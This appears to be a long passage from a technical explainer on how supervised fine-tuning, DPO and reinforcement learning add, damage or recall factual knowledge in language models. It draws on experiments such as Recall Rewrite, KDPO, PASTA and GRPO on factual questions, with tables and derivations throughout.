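One remedy is to stop the model from learning new facts. Each layer of these networks has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Kaplan and colleagues trained one part and froze the other.

| Parameters trained | Unknown answers learned | Known answers learned | Held-out facts still right |
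|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All, with no Unknown questions | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers still taught the model to answer in the right format, but the model learned almost no new facts and forgot almost no old ones. In larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training all the attention parameters still caused forgetting, so the researchers had to train only one of the attention matrices.

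The other remedy, self-distillation, lets the model learn new facts. The researchers trained the model for one pass on known questions and saved a frozen copy, the teacher. They then continued with the full mixture, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(\theta)$$

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss. The second is the KL divergence between the teacher and the model, weighted by λ. It works much like the KL penalty in RLHF, with the teacher as the reference model. With the KL term, the model learned 93.4% of the Unknown answers, and held-out accuracy ended at 91%, about 2 points below its peak. Methods that limit how far the parameters move, rather than the output probabilities, did much worse. These methods, which include LoRA (training a small set of added parameters), ended with held-out accuracy between 80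 and 83% at their best settings.

The gain on ordinary SFT data is less certain. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, and tested it on 229 facts. The model scored 82% before fine-tuning and ended at 79.5% with standard SFT, 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. The net loss from standard SFT was 2.6 points, or about six questions. They report a loss of 7.4 points because they measure from the highest score in any run.

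### Habit, capacity or interference?

In a 2023 talk about truthfulness, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, offered an early explanation of why learning one fact damages another. In his example, as The Decoder reported it, the training data include a question about the genre of Star Wars, with the answer "Sci-Fi". A model that already has this fact learns to answer from its existing knowledge. If the data also include a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the model has never encountered the answer, "Solo", it learns to produce a plausible title without having the fact, even though the example is true.

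Goldberg (2023) argues in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that if the model only memorises a question-answer pair containing a fact it does not know, the training does little harm but also little good, because SFT is meant to improve answers to other questions. If the model does generalise from the pair, Goldberg argues, it learns to make things up. A reader of the essay objected that this assumes the model's knowledge stays fixed, when training that updates all the parameters could store the new fact, as pretraining would.

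Gekhman and colleagues updated all the parameters and still saw the damage. It even spread to other kinds of question, since learning where unfamiliar places are made the model worse at saying who founded a company. They took this as a sign that the model had learned a general tendency to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support.

Kaplan and colleagues compared this answering habit with two other explanations. The model might have limited capacity, so that new facts push out old ones, or new facts might interfere with old ones that the network represents similarly.

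To separate the three, they taught the small model which country each of many invented places belongs to. Some places had realistic names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions, countries and training were otherwise the same, and the model learned all the new facts in both cases.

With a million realistic names, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With a million random identifiers, it fell by no more than 4. At 10,000 facts, the researchers also tried names in which they had replaced one or two pieces with random ones. The more closely the network represented the invented names to those of real cities before training, the more it forgot:

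| Invented names | Similarity to real cities before training | Loss on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simple model of memory explains this pattern. Suppose the network stores each fact as a link between a vector for the subject, $k$, and a vector for the answer, $u$. One training step on a new subject j with the answer a then changes the score of any answer y for an old subject h by

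$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta \,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u} \rangle \,\langle k_j,\; k_h \rangle$$

where η is the learning rate, $\bar{u}$ is the average of the answer vectors weighted by the model's current probabilities, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of "Greece" also rises for Milan, because the vectors for Bergadena and Milan are similar. A random identifier has less in common with Milan, so the same lesson barely affects it. After enough such steps, "Greece" can overtake "Italy". The facts most at risk are those where the right answer was only slightly ahead to begin with, which fits the larger losses on MaybeKnown facts.

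The experiment is strong evidence that interference causes the forgetting. Limited capacity can't explain why a million facts caused so much forgetting with one kind of name and so little with another. Capacity could still matter in a model closer to its limit. Storing one country out of about 200 takes less than eight bits, so a million such facts may be far from filling a network with 1.5 billion parameters.

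The answering habit is harder to rule out. The random identifiers did less harm to known facts than the realistic names did, which suggests that practice in giving unfamiliar answers isn't enough to cause the damage. But all the test questions were about facts the model knew well, and a habit of guessing would show mainly on questions it can't answer.

In an earlier experiment, Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the examples were Unknown and replaced the Unknown answers with "I don't know". The damage from long training disappeared. This result also doesn't show whether the damage came from practice in guessing or from new facts interfering with old ones, because the change removed both the practice and the new facts.

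It is also unclear whether interference erases a fact or only stops the model from recalling it. Kaplan and colleagues think some of the lost facts may still be in the network. If so, later training might help the model recall them again.

### Training only on what the model can recall

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested the guessing habit more directly, by changing the example answers themselves. They started with 3,467 prompts and human-written answers from the public dataset OASST1. Their method, Recall Rewrite, removes from each answer whatever the base model can't recall:

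1. An assistant model, GPT-5 mini, splits the answer into separate claims and marks those that require knowledge.
2. For each marked claim, it writes five different questions, and the base model answers each of them twice.
3. The assistant judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one.
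4. The assistant rewrites the original answer without the unknown claims. If too little is left, it replaces the answer with a refusal.

For the base model Qwen3 4B, Recall Rewrite removed 21% of the claims that required knowledge and turned 302 answers into refusals. It doesn't check whether the claims it removes are true. For example, one human-written answer correctly put dark matter at about 85% of the matter in the universe. The base model gave 27% every time, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so Recall Rewrite deleted the correct figure.

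A controlled version of the experiment bears on Schulman's argument. The researchers built three training sets with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals, but varied which claims they kept in the other answers. They then asked each model for biographies of 500 people. The model trained only on known claims refused 214 times, the one trained on equal numbers of known and unknown claims refused 13 times, and the one trained only on unknown claims refused 4 times. A model seems to learn to refuse when it lacks knowledge only if the other answers it trains on stay within what it knows. The comparison covers one model and one dataset, and the answers with only unknown claims were also somewhat shorter. Even so, it is good evidence that SFT can teach a model to guess, whatever causes it to forget old facts.

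### Fewer errors, but also fewer facts

The full method gave these results on the 500 biographies:

| | Standard SFT | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that the evidence supports | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Refusals | 4 | 252 |
| Supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |

The model became more reliable by making far fewer claims, without learning any new facts. These figures imply that false claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000, while true claims halved.

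About 12 of the 20 points of improvement come from skipping people on whom the standard model was less accurate, and about 8 come from better answers about the rest. Both models answered for 248 of the 500 people, and the standard model's claims about those 248 were already 49% correct. The refusals were mostly well placed. For nine in ten of the people whom only the Recall Rewrite model refused to write about, fewer than 40% of the standard model's claims were correct. When asked about the Danish archer Maja Jager, for example, the standard model described a Swedish singer who had won a television talent show.

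When both models answered, the average biography went from 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims to 10.3 true and 8.0 false with the Recall Rewrite model. About 44% of that model's claims were still false, and its guesses were no more accurate than before.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does compared with a missing answer. A reader who would otherwise believe in the Swedish singer is better off with a refusal. The drawback is clearer on WildHalu, a test with 500 people, products and places that are generally better known. There the supported share rose from 76.6% to 84.2%, but 8 of the 55 refusals concerned subjects that the standard model mostly got right. For one of these, the anti-clotting drug Lovenox, all 21 of the standard model's claims were correct.

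Some of the gain is possible without this drawback. An earlier filter, UNIT-cut, removes claims to which the base model assigns a low probability. In Becker and colleagues' comparison, it raised the share of supported claims in biographies to 45.1%, with only 3 refusals and 5,043 supported claims, almost as many as standard SFT. FLAME, which replaces human-written answers to factual prompts with the base model's own, brought no improvement.

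Recall Rewrite also misjudges what a model knows. For 19% of the claims it removed, the base model's answers never contradicted the claim but were too vague or off the point. In seven cases the assistant model wrote a refusal although it had removed nothing, including for a logic puzzle about pizza that required no stored facts. A stricter assistant or better questions could avoid some of these losses, but a claim that the base model really can't recall has to come from another source.

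## Can preference pairs teach a fact the model does not hold?

A model might learn a missing fact from a preference pair whose chosen answer states it, depending on how DPO changes the probability of each answer.

### What one update does

For a single pair, the DPO loss is −log σ(z), where z is β[g(y_w) − g(y_l)]. The slope of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), and the reference model's probabilities are constants, so they drop out of the derivative. The result is the gradient that Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, use in their analysis:

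$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[s\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big], \qquad s = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_l) - g(y_w)\,]\big)$$

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the first term raises the chosen answer's probability and the second lowers the rejected answer's. The weight s starts at one half and shrinks as the gap between the two gains grows.

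The SFT gradient for the same chosen answer is $-\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$. The first term of the DPO gradient is this vector multiplied by βs, which is 0.05 at the start of training if β is 0.1. A small constant factor matters little because common optimisers rescale their steps. In principle, a preference pair can therefore teach the model a new fact in the same way as an SFT example.

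Pan and colleagues show that DPO essentially reduces to SFT on the chosen answers when those answers stay fixed and the current model keeps generating new rejected ones. A model's probabilities must add up to one, so if all its samples get the same weight, pushing each one down as often as the model generates it has no net effect on average. Only the push towards the chosen answers remains. In the usual offline set-up, the rejected answers never change, and DPO keeps pushing down the same ones.

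### How the loss can fall without the fact

Suppose the model has never stored the bridge's opening year. Before training, the correct answer, 1931, has a log-probability of −20, and the most probable wrong answer, 1913, has −2. After some training with β = 0.1, their log-probabilities are −15 and −12.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 1931 (chosen) | 2 in a billion | 3 in 10 million |
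| Probability of 1913 (rejected) | 13.5% | 6 in a million |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Weight s | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| SFT loss on 1931, for comparison | 20 | 15 |

The chosen answer's log-probability has risen by 5 and the rejected answer's has fallen by 10, so the loss is −log σ(0.1 × 15), or about 0.20. By DPO's measure, the model has learned most of what it can from the pair. Yet it would write 1931 only about three times in 10 million attempts, and nearly all the probability that 1913 lost has gone to other answers, such as 1924.

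The push towards 1931 has also weakened to about a third of its original strength. If the gap between the gains grew to 60, mostly because 1913 kept falling, the loss would be 0.002 and the push would be 200 times weaker than at the start, even if the model still did not give 1931. The SFT loss, by contrast, approaches zero only if the model actually gives 1931.

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) makes the same point using an example with three possible answers and one preference pair, which ranks the first answer above the second. A model that gives the first answer 20% of the time, the second never and the third 80% of the time has a DPO loss of zero. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a practical obstacle to teaching facts, because when the right answer starts out very improbable, DPO lowers the probability of the wrong answer instead of raising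 that of the right one.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

In the worked example, the probability of the chosen answer, 1931, at least rose, but preference tuning can also lower it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied cases in which the chosen answer's probability falls even as the loss steadily decreases, which they call likelihood displacement. Earlier researchers had blamed long answers, large datasets or limited model capacity, but Razin and colleagues showed that it happens even with one prompt and single-token answers.

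Each of their prompts contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned three models on the preferred replies, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this ten times. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to a low of 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%. Much of that probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes", but with "Sure" preferred to "Yes", tokens like "No" and "Never" gained.

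The explanation lies in how the model represents its answers. For each token z, the network has a vector $W_z$, and it gives z a higher score the better this vector matches the current hidden state. In a simplified model of one training step on a single-token pair, the change in the log-probability of any other token z is, up to a constant shared by all of them, proportional to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle$$

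If the two answers have similar vectors, subtracting one from the other cancels most of what they share. "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, so the remaining vector can point towards a different answer, even "Yes". The similarity also causes training to lower the probability of the chosen answer along with that of the rejected one.

This matters for factual pairs, which often differ only in a name or a number, as in "The bridge opened in 1931" and "The bridge opened in 1913." Razin and colleagues didn't test years, so it is a guess that such pairs are badly affected, but their analysis gives a reason to worry. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO leaves an answer's probability unchanged if the answer never appears in the pairs, but their proof treats each answer as independent of the rest. In a real network all answers share parameters, so a wrong year that appears in none of the pairs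 can become the most likely answer.

The effect can be avoided. Razin and colleagues scored the pairs in a public preference dataset by how similar the hidden states of their two answers were. Training on the 512 most similar pairs lowered the probability of the chosen answers, while training on the 512 least similar raised it. They also tried to make Llama 3 8B refuse more unsafe requests by training it on pairs of its own answers. In over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, and the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74% to 33%. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers raised the refusal rate instead. Adding an SFT term for the chosen answer to the loss also raised it, but by less.

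*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* finds that DPO can reverse some preferences when no setting of the model's parameters can reproduce the reward behind them. In that case, its result also depends heavily on which pairs the dataset contains.

### Pairs that did teach new facts

The best evidence that pairs can store a fact comes from knowledge editing, in which researchers change individual facts in a trained model. Rozner, Battash and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization*, used no SFT or continued pretraining on the new facts beforehand. Their method, KDPO, edits one fact at a time:

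1. The model answers the question greedily, and this answer becomes the rejected one. The new fact is the chosen answer.
2. The model trains on the pair for eight steps.
3. The model answers again, and the new output replaces the old rejected answer. The process stops when the output matches the new fact, or after ten rounds.

KDPO also supplies the correct preceding tokens at every position. To teach the model that Lionel Messi was born in "Milan, Italy", it supplies "Milan" and uses the model's prediction for the next token in the rejected answer. The model probably predicts "Italy", which matches the chosen answer, so the two terms of the gradient cancel and that token adds nothing to the update. Ordinary DPO would use the complete old answer, "Rosario, Argentina", as the rejected one and might also weaken the link between Rosario and Argentina.

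One of the test sets consists of false facts about well-known subjects. A model is very unlikely to have stored a specific falsehood that researchers made up, so for practical purposes these are missing facts. Rozner and colleagues compared KDPO and ordinary DPO with FT-M, a method that trains a single layer of the network on the answer alone, using the SFT loss. KDPO also changes only one layer. After 500 edits in a row, the models gave the new answer, on the original or a rephrased question, this often:

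| Model | FT-M (answers alone) | Ordinary DPO | KDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 66.1% | 66.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 74.7% | 77.1% | 84.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 93.5% | 80.6% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.6% | 79.1% | 84.5% |

So pairs alone taught new facts about as well as answers alone. The result was similar for true facts added to the database Wikidata after July 2022. GPT-J was the model least likely to have known these facts already, because it came out in 2021. It learned 71% of them with ordinary DPO, 72% with KDPO and 58% with FT-M. In most comparisons, models trained on pairs also kept more of their answers to unrelated questions. After training on the false facts, Llama 3 kept 33% of these answers with KDPO, 18% with ordinary DPO and 5% with FT-M.

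KDPO avoids the problem in the worked example because it keeps training until the model produces 1931, even if the loss is already low. If the model switches from 1913 to 1924, then 1924 becomes the next rejected answer. This procedure is close to the case in which, according to Pan and colleagues, DPO turns into SFT. KDPO also trains much more forcefully than most preference tuning, with an average of 29 steps on each fact and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, a hundred times that of the original DPO recipe.

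The success rates are probably too high. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that many tests of knowledge editing feed the model the correct earlier tokens while it answers, so an early mistake can't affect the rest. When the model had to write the whole answer itself, scores fell for every method, and most for the weaker methods. Some of the outputs in Rozner and colleagues' paper, such as "Olympicus Blue Jackbers" where the target was "Columbus Blue Bombers", look like they came from this kind of test.

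The models also struggled to use the new facts. When a question required a reasoning step from the new fact or referred to its subject by another name, KDPO's average accuracy after 100 edits ranged from 37% to 52% across models. As with the invented biographies in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, training on one wording of a fact mostly taught the model to answer the training question and close variants of it.

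### News articles in three stages

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *PASTA*, report a larger improvement on facts that were certainly new to the model. They used 128 Japanese entertainment news articles from May to July 2024 to teach Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data end in December 2023. Each round of their method begins with continued pretraining (further next-word training on documents) on 200 paraphrases of each article. They then run SFT on 50 questions and answers per article, followed by DPO on the same questions, with the correct answer as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected.

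Before any training, the model answered 2% of the questions correctly. In the first round it reached 14% after continued pretraining, 38% after SFT and 67% after DPO. On newly written questions about the same articles it scored 54%. With ten times as many questions and answers, it reached 82% on new questions after two rounds.

Before DPO began, the model had already trained on every article in 200 wordings and on every chosen answer word by word. DPO therefore had no new facts to supply, although it appears at first to have taught the model more than either of the other stages. It could still have strengthened weakly stored facts, because its first term amounts to another pass over the correct answers.

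Some of the gain came from the model leaving out invented details, not from a change in the facts it stored. For one question, the model had to name the three songs by the singer Fujii Kaze that led a chart in Thailand. After SFT, it named all three in the right order but added a made-up claim that one had been number one for six weeks in a row, and the grader marked the answer wrong. After DPO, it gave only the same three songs, and the grader marked the answer right.

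Leaving out one stage at a time gives a better idea of what each contributes. These are the scores on new questions:

| Stages in each round | After one round | Best of six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, SFT and DPO | 54% | 68% |
| Documents and SFT | 25% | 46% |
| Documents and DPO | 30% | 30% |
| SFT and DPO | 9% | 32% |

Without the documents, the first round of DPO raised the score on the training questions only from 8% to 15%, compared with 38% to 67% in the full method. DPO thus seems to work best on facts the model has already learned from documents. The numbers are rough, because each is based on 100 questions. The full method and the version without DPO are identical up to the end of the first SFT stage, yet they scored 38% and 25% at that point.

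### When the rejected answer is correct

In PASTA's first round, most of the model's own answers were wrong, so rejecting them made sense. A follow-up, *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026), examines the case where continued pretraining has worked well and most of the model's answers are right. It treats storing a fact and recalling it as separate problems, and uses preference pairs only for recall.

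Their first test used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. They trained Llama 3 8B on 449 million tokens of synthetic text about 265 of these stories and articles, which raised its score when answering without the originals from 41.24% to 56.21%. They then wrote new questions and built 52,582 preference pairs, using a correct answer as the chosen response and the trained model's own answer as the rejected one. GPT-5 mini checked the rejected answers against the source and marked about two thirds of them correct.

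Standard DPO at its original settings made the model worse. The model's best score during training was 52.77%, and it ended at 47.01%. Part of the decline came from answers in a broken format. With a lower learning rate, and after filtering out rejected answers that were actually correct, DPO roughly matched the model's score before DPO but never clearly exceeded it.

The gradient explains the damage. In one case from the second test, the fact is that the footballer Brian Kidd played for Arsenal from 1974 to 1976. The chosen answer is "Arsenal F.C." and the model's own answer might be "Brian Kidd was a player of Arsenal F.C." Both give the right club, so the pair contains no information about the fact. DPO still lowers the probability of the whole second answer, including the club. The gradient's first term raises the club's probability only in the short form, so the pair most consistently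 teaches the model to be brief. If most pairs are like this, the model learns a change of style and loses some of its ways of stating what it knows.

Throwing out such pairs would not remove the style bias from the remaining ones, whose chosen answers are also in the short form. Yamamoto and Kawahara therefore keep them and swap the two answers. With Δ for g(y_w) − g(y_l), the loss for pair i in their style-debiased version is

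$$\mathcal{L}_i = c_i\big[-\log \sigma(\beta \Delta_i)\big] + (1 - c_i)\,\frac{p}{1-p}\,\big[-\log \sigma(-\beta \Delta_i)\big]$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the rejected answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and p is the share of pairs with a wrong rejected answer. The minus sign inside the second σ does the swapping. If two pairs out of five have a wrong rejected answer, p is 0.4 and each swapped pair has a weight of two thirds. The two normal pairs then push towards the chosen style with a total strength of 2, and the three swapped pairs push away from it with a total strength of 3 × ⅔, which is also 2. The style pushes cancel, and the push towards the correct fact in the two normal pairs is left over. An extra penalty keeps the correct answers in the swapped pairs from becoming less probable than they were at the start.

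The cancellation is exact only at the first step, and only if the difference in style is the same in every pair. As a side effect, early versions of the method taught the model not to stop, because every chosen answer ends with an end-of-text token and most pairs were swapped. Yamamoto and Kawahara had to leave that token out of the preference loss.

On QuALITY, the debiased method reached 59.17%, using about a fortieth of the tokens that further continued pretraining would have needed for the same gain. That score comes from the best checkpoint of one run, so the improvement is less certain than it suggests. Over three runs, the best checkpoints averaged 58.6% and the final ones 56.8%, barely above the 56.21% measured before this training. At the same learning rate, standard DPO peaked at 56.01%, or 56.13% after removing pairs whose rejected answer was correct, so the swap seems to help.

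The swapped pairs may help partly because of their style. They favour the model's own longer answers, which often give reasons before choosing an option. The average reply grew from 28 words to 200. On the questions that only the debiased model answered correctly, those reasons usually contained the answer. Thinking helps models recall stored facts in a similar way, and some of the gain may have the same cause.

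The second test, AToKE, has a much clearer result. It covers 8,819 subjects, each with an older and a newer fact. Kidd, for example, played for Manchester United before he joined Arsenal, and the model has to name the right club for the period in question. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.086 before training on the facts and 0.885 after continued pretraining on paraphrases, questions and answers about them. Standard DPO then lowered the score to 0.738, while the debiased version raised it to 0.982. Two other models followed the same pattern:

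| Model | Rejected answers that were correct | Continued pretraining only | Then standard DPO | Then debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 87% | 0.844 | 0.485 | 0.890 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 0.885 | 0.738 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 27% | 0.684 | 0.673 | 0.916 |

Standard DPO did the most harm where most of the rejected answers were correct and almost none where most were wrong, as expected from the explanation. But three models are too few to confirm it, and each AToKE result comes from a single run. The debiased Llama model wrote far longer answers, averaging 272 words, and the grader accepted any answer that included the right fact without contradicting it. In a sample of the longest answers, however, nearly all the text was one or two sentences repeated, so the model wasn't scoring by listing many guesses.

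Qwen3 lost some stored facts even with the debiased method. On questions that specified a period and asked about the newer fact, it correctly answered 725 that it had previously missed, but missed 1,001 that it had previously answered correctly. In 72% of these new errors, it gave the answer for a different subject, which looks like the interference that Kaplan and colleagues found in SFT.

Yamamoto and Kawahara conclude that the gains come from better recall. Standard DPO used the same correct answers as its chosen responses and gained nothing, so seeing those answers again wasn't enough. This is good evidence, but it doesn't rule out that the model stored something new, because the two methods also differ in how strongly they reinforce the chosen answers. Neither test can show that preference pairs teach missing facts, since the model had already trained on text about every fact tested.

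### Pairs, answers and documents compared

A direct test would take facts that the model certainly lacks, such as invented ones, and teach them to three copies of the model. One copy would train only on preference pairs, one only on the same correct answers through SFT, and one only on documents. All three would get equal amounts of training and then answer reworded and reversed questions about the facts. No published study appears to have compared all three methods this way, but several have run parts of the comparison.

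Rozner and colleagues compared pairs with answers, and found them about equal when the training works on one fact at a time. Liu and colleagues compared pairs with next-word training on short factual statements. They used base models and facts from two collections, PopQA and Wikidata. For the rejected answers they took wrong answers to which the model gave a high probability. They also tried both kinds of training together, by adding the next-word loss to the DPO loss. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly:

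| Facts and model | Before | DPO alone | Next-word training alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Qwen3 4B | 13.1 | 9.7 | 30.0 | 37.7 |
| PopQA, Qwen3 8B | 16.3 | 13.1 | 38.5 | 48.6 |
| PopQA, Llama 3 8B | 23.7 | 15.7 | 13.4 | 50.2 |
| Wikidata, Qwen3 4B | 20.7 | 33.8 | 37.4 | 46.2 |
| Wikidata, Qwen3 8B | 24.0 | 38.5 | 31.5 | 47.6 |
| Wikidata, Llama 3 8B | 27.6 | 54.4 | 53.2 | 64.7 |

DPO alone raised accuracy on Wikidata but lowered it on PopQA. The reason may be that the right answer was less often among the model's most probable answers on PopQA to begin with. Liu and colleagues found that, before training, the right answer was among them for 67 to 74% of the Wikidata questions but only 32 to 49% of the PopQA questions.

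DPO also lowered this second measure, the share of questions with the right answer among the model's top candidates, in all six comparisons. With Llama 3 on Wikidata, that share fell from 74% to 63% even though accuracy nearly doubled. The model became much better at picking some right answers that were already among its top candidates, but other right answers dropped off the list. Next-word training raised the share in five of the six cases. The exception was Llama 3 on PopQA, where accuracy also fell, so the settings may not have suited that model.

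Adding the next-word loss gave the best accuracy every time. This loss pushes the model towards the right answer with a strength that doesn't weaken as the wrong answer becomes less likely, which was missing from the worked example.

Work on reinforcement learning also suggests that the SFT-like push is what stores a fact. To teach new facts, *From Memorization to Absorption* (Hou, An and colleagues, 2026) adds the correct answer to the model's own samples and trains on that answer with what is in effect a weighted SFT gradient. In *SE-Bench* (2026), models had to memorise new names for existing programming functions. SFT worked, standard reinforcement learning scored zero, and a version of reinforcement learning made to resemble SFT also worked. Storage collapsed again when the researchers restored the penalties for bad answers.

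PASTA comes closest to the full comparison, because it has documents, answers and pairs for the same 128 articles. After one round, the model scored 6% on the training questions with SFT alone, and between 8 and 18% in three separate runs with documents alone. PASTA does not include a run of DPO on the untouched model, although Yamamoto and Kawahara's procedure already generates the pairs for it.

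## Can rewarding correct answers bring out facts the model already holds?

Reinforcement learning with correctness rewards only marks the model's own answers right or wrong, so it can't supply a missing fact unless the model guesses it. It could still help when the model holds a fact but fails to recall it, because the right answer is then one the model might write.

### Rewarding short answers

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested this on questions that need no reasoning. They told three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to reply with a single name or term and no intermediate steps. For each training question, the model wrote five answers. A larger model, Qwen2.5 72B, compared each answer with the reference answer and gave a reward of 1 if the two matched in meaning and 0 if they didn't. The models trained with GRPO for eight passes through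 up to 10,000 questions from Natural Questions (real Google searches), TriviaQA, PopQA or SimpleQA.

The researchers wanted to measure recall of facts that the training hadn't covered. For every test question, they found the most similar training questions and used Qwen2.5 72B to check whether any of them asked for the same fact in different words. For example, a question about the year the Titanic sank would be removed if the training set asked when the ship went down. The filter removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions from Natural Questions, but it allowed questions about closely related facts. A question about who wrote the Harry Potter series could stay in the test even if the training set asked who created Hermione Granger.

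Yang and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three other ways of using the same training questions:

- SFT trained the model on the reference answers.
- DPO used the reference answer as the chosen one. The rejected one was the model's most frequent wrong answer in 16 attempts.
- Rejection fine-tuning sampled answers from the model, threw away the wrong ones and ran SFT on the rest. In this version the model answered each question five times, and the researchers kept one correct answer if there was any. After one pass of training they drew new answers from the updated model, and they repeated the cycle up to 15 times.

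These are the percentages of test questions answered correctly on two of the four sets:

| | Natural Questions: Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | PopQA: Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.15 | 22.79 | 21.42 | 23.52 | 21.07 | 16.96 |
| SFT | 29.45 | 25.39 | 23.67 | 29.52 | 25.74 | 22.07 |
| DPO | 30.48 | 23.06 | 22.94 | 24.49 | 21.28 | 17.82 |
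| Rejection fine-tuning | 36.70 | 25.33 | 27.03 | 27.75 | 25.93 | 21.16 |
| Reinforcement learning | 46.39 | 36.91 | 34.12 | 31.44 | 27.48 | 22.27 |

On Natural Questions, reinforcement learning added 16 points for Llama. Rejection fine-tuning added less than 7, and SFT and DPO made almost no difference. The SFT model learned its training answers well, but this hardly helped on the test. This also makes leftover overlap between training and test, the Hermione Granger problem, less of a concern, because if overlap explained the gains, SFT should have benefited too.

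However, the advantage of reinforcement learning over SFT depends on the questions. On PopQA, SFT achieved at least 73% of the gain from reinforcement learning in every model, and 96% in Qwen. PopQA's questions come from a small set of relations, such as director, genre and capital, so a model can probably learn from the examples what kind of answer each relation needs.

The gains on Natural Questions were similar with another reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, and in larger models. Qwen2.5 72B's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 49.6%. Taking a majority vote over 32 answers from the model before reinforcement learning barely helped. The training must therefore have changed which answer the model gives most often, rather than just making it give the same answer more consistently.

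### Which errors the training repairs

Before training, Yang and colleagues also drew 128 answers to each test question and counted how many were right. They then looked at the questions for which the model's greedy answer was wrong, and checked how many of those it got right after training. Repairs on Natural Questions depended heavily on how often the right answer had appeared before:

| Right answers among 128 before training | Errors repaired |
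|---|---|
| None | 6 to 13% |
| 9 to 16 | About 52% |
| 65 or more | About 84% |

The training set contained none of these questions, so the model never received a reward for answering them. Training must have changed something more general about how the model gets from a question to an answer, although the study doesn't identify what.

Yang and colleagues take the repairs in the first row as a sign that the model already held some of those facts but had great difficulty retrieving them. That is plausible, since 128 attempts can easily miss a rare answer. If the model gives the right answer once in 200 attempts on average, there is a 53% chance that it never does so in 128.

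The pass@k results are consistent with this. After reinforcement learning, the model did as well in one or two attempts at a question as it had in 16 or 32 before. The difference shrank with more attempts, and by 256 the original model could usually produce the same facts. So reinforcement learning mostly made the model more likely to give right answers it could already produce. Success within 256 attempts is weaker evidence that the model had stored a fact, because with so many attempts it could also guess correctly by luck.

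### Why the hardest questions taught the most

Yang and colleagues then sorted the training questions in the same way and trained separately on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard ones. For each difficulty level, they calculated the share of the full training set's gain that it recovered, averaged across all three models on Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

| Training questions | Right answers among 128 before training | Share of the full gain |
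|---|---|---|
| Hard | None | 83% |
| Medium | 3 to 64 | 70% |
| Easy | 65 or more | 31% |

Training on a larger set of hard and medium questions recovered the full gain. The hard questions would be expected to help least, because they make up only about 18% of the training data and GRPO learns nothing from a question when all five answers are wrong.

However, the model got 40 attempts at each question over the eight passes. At one right answer in 200, about 18% of such questions would produce at least one success even if the model didn't improve along the way. When a success does come, it counts for a lot. If a share p of the answers in a group are right, the GRPO formula gives these advantages:

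$$\hat{A}_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

If only one of five answers is right, it gets an advantage of +2, but if four are right, each gets only +0.5. If all five are right, as often happens with easy questions, the question contributes nothing. Early successes also make later ones more likely. The average reward on the hard questions started near zero and rose steadily in all three models.

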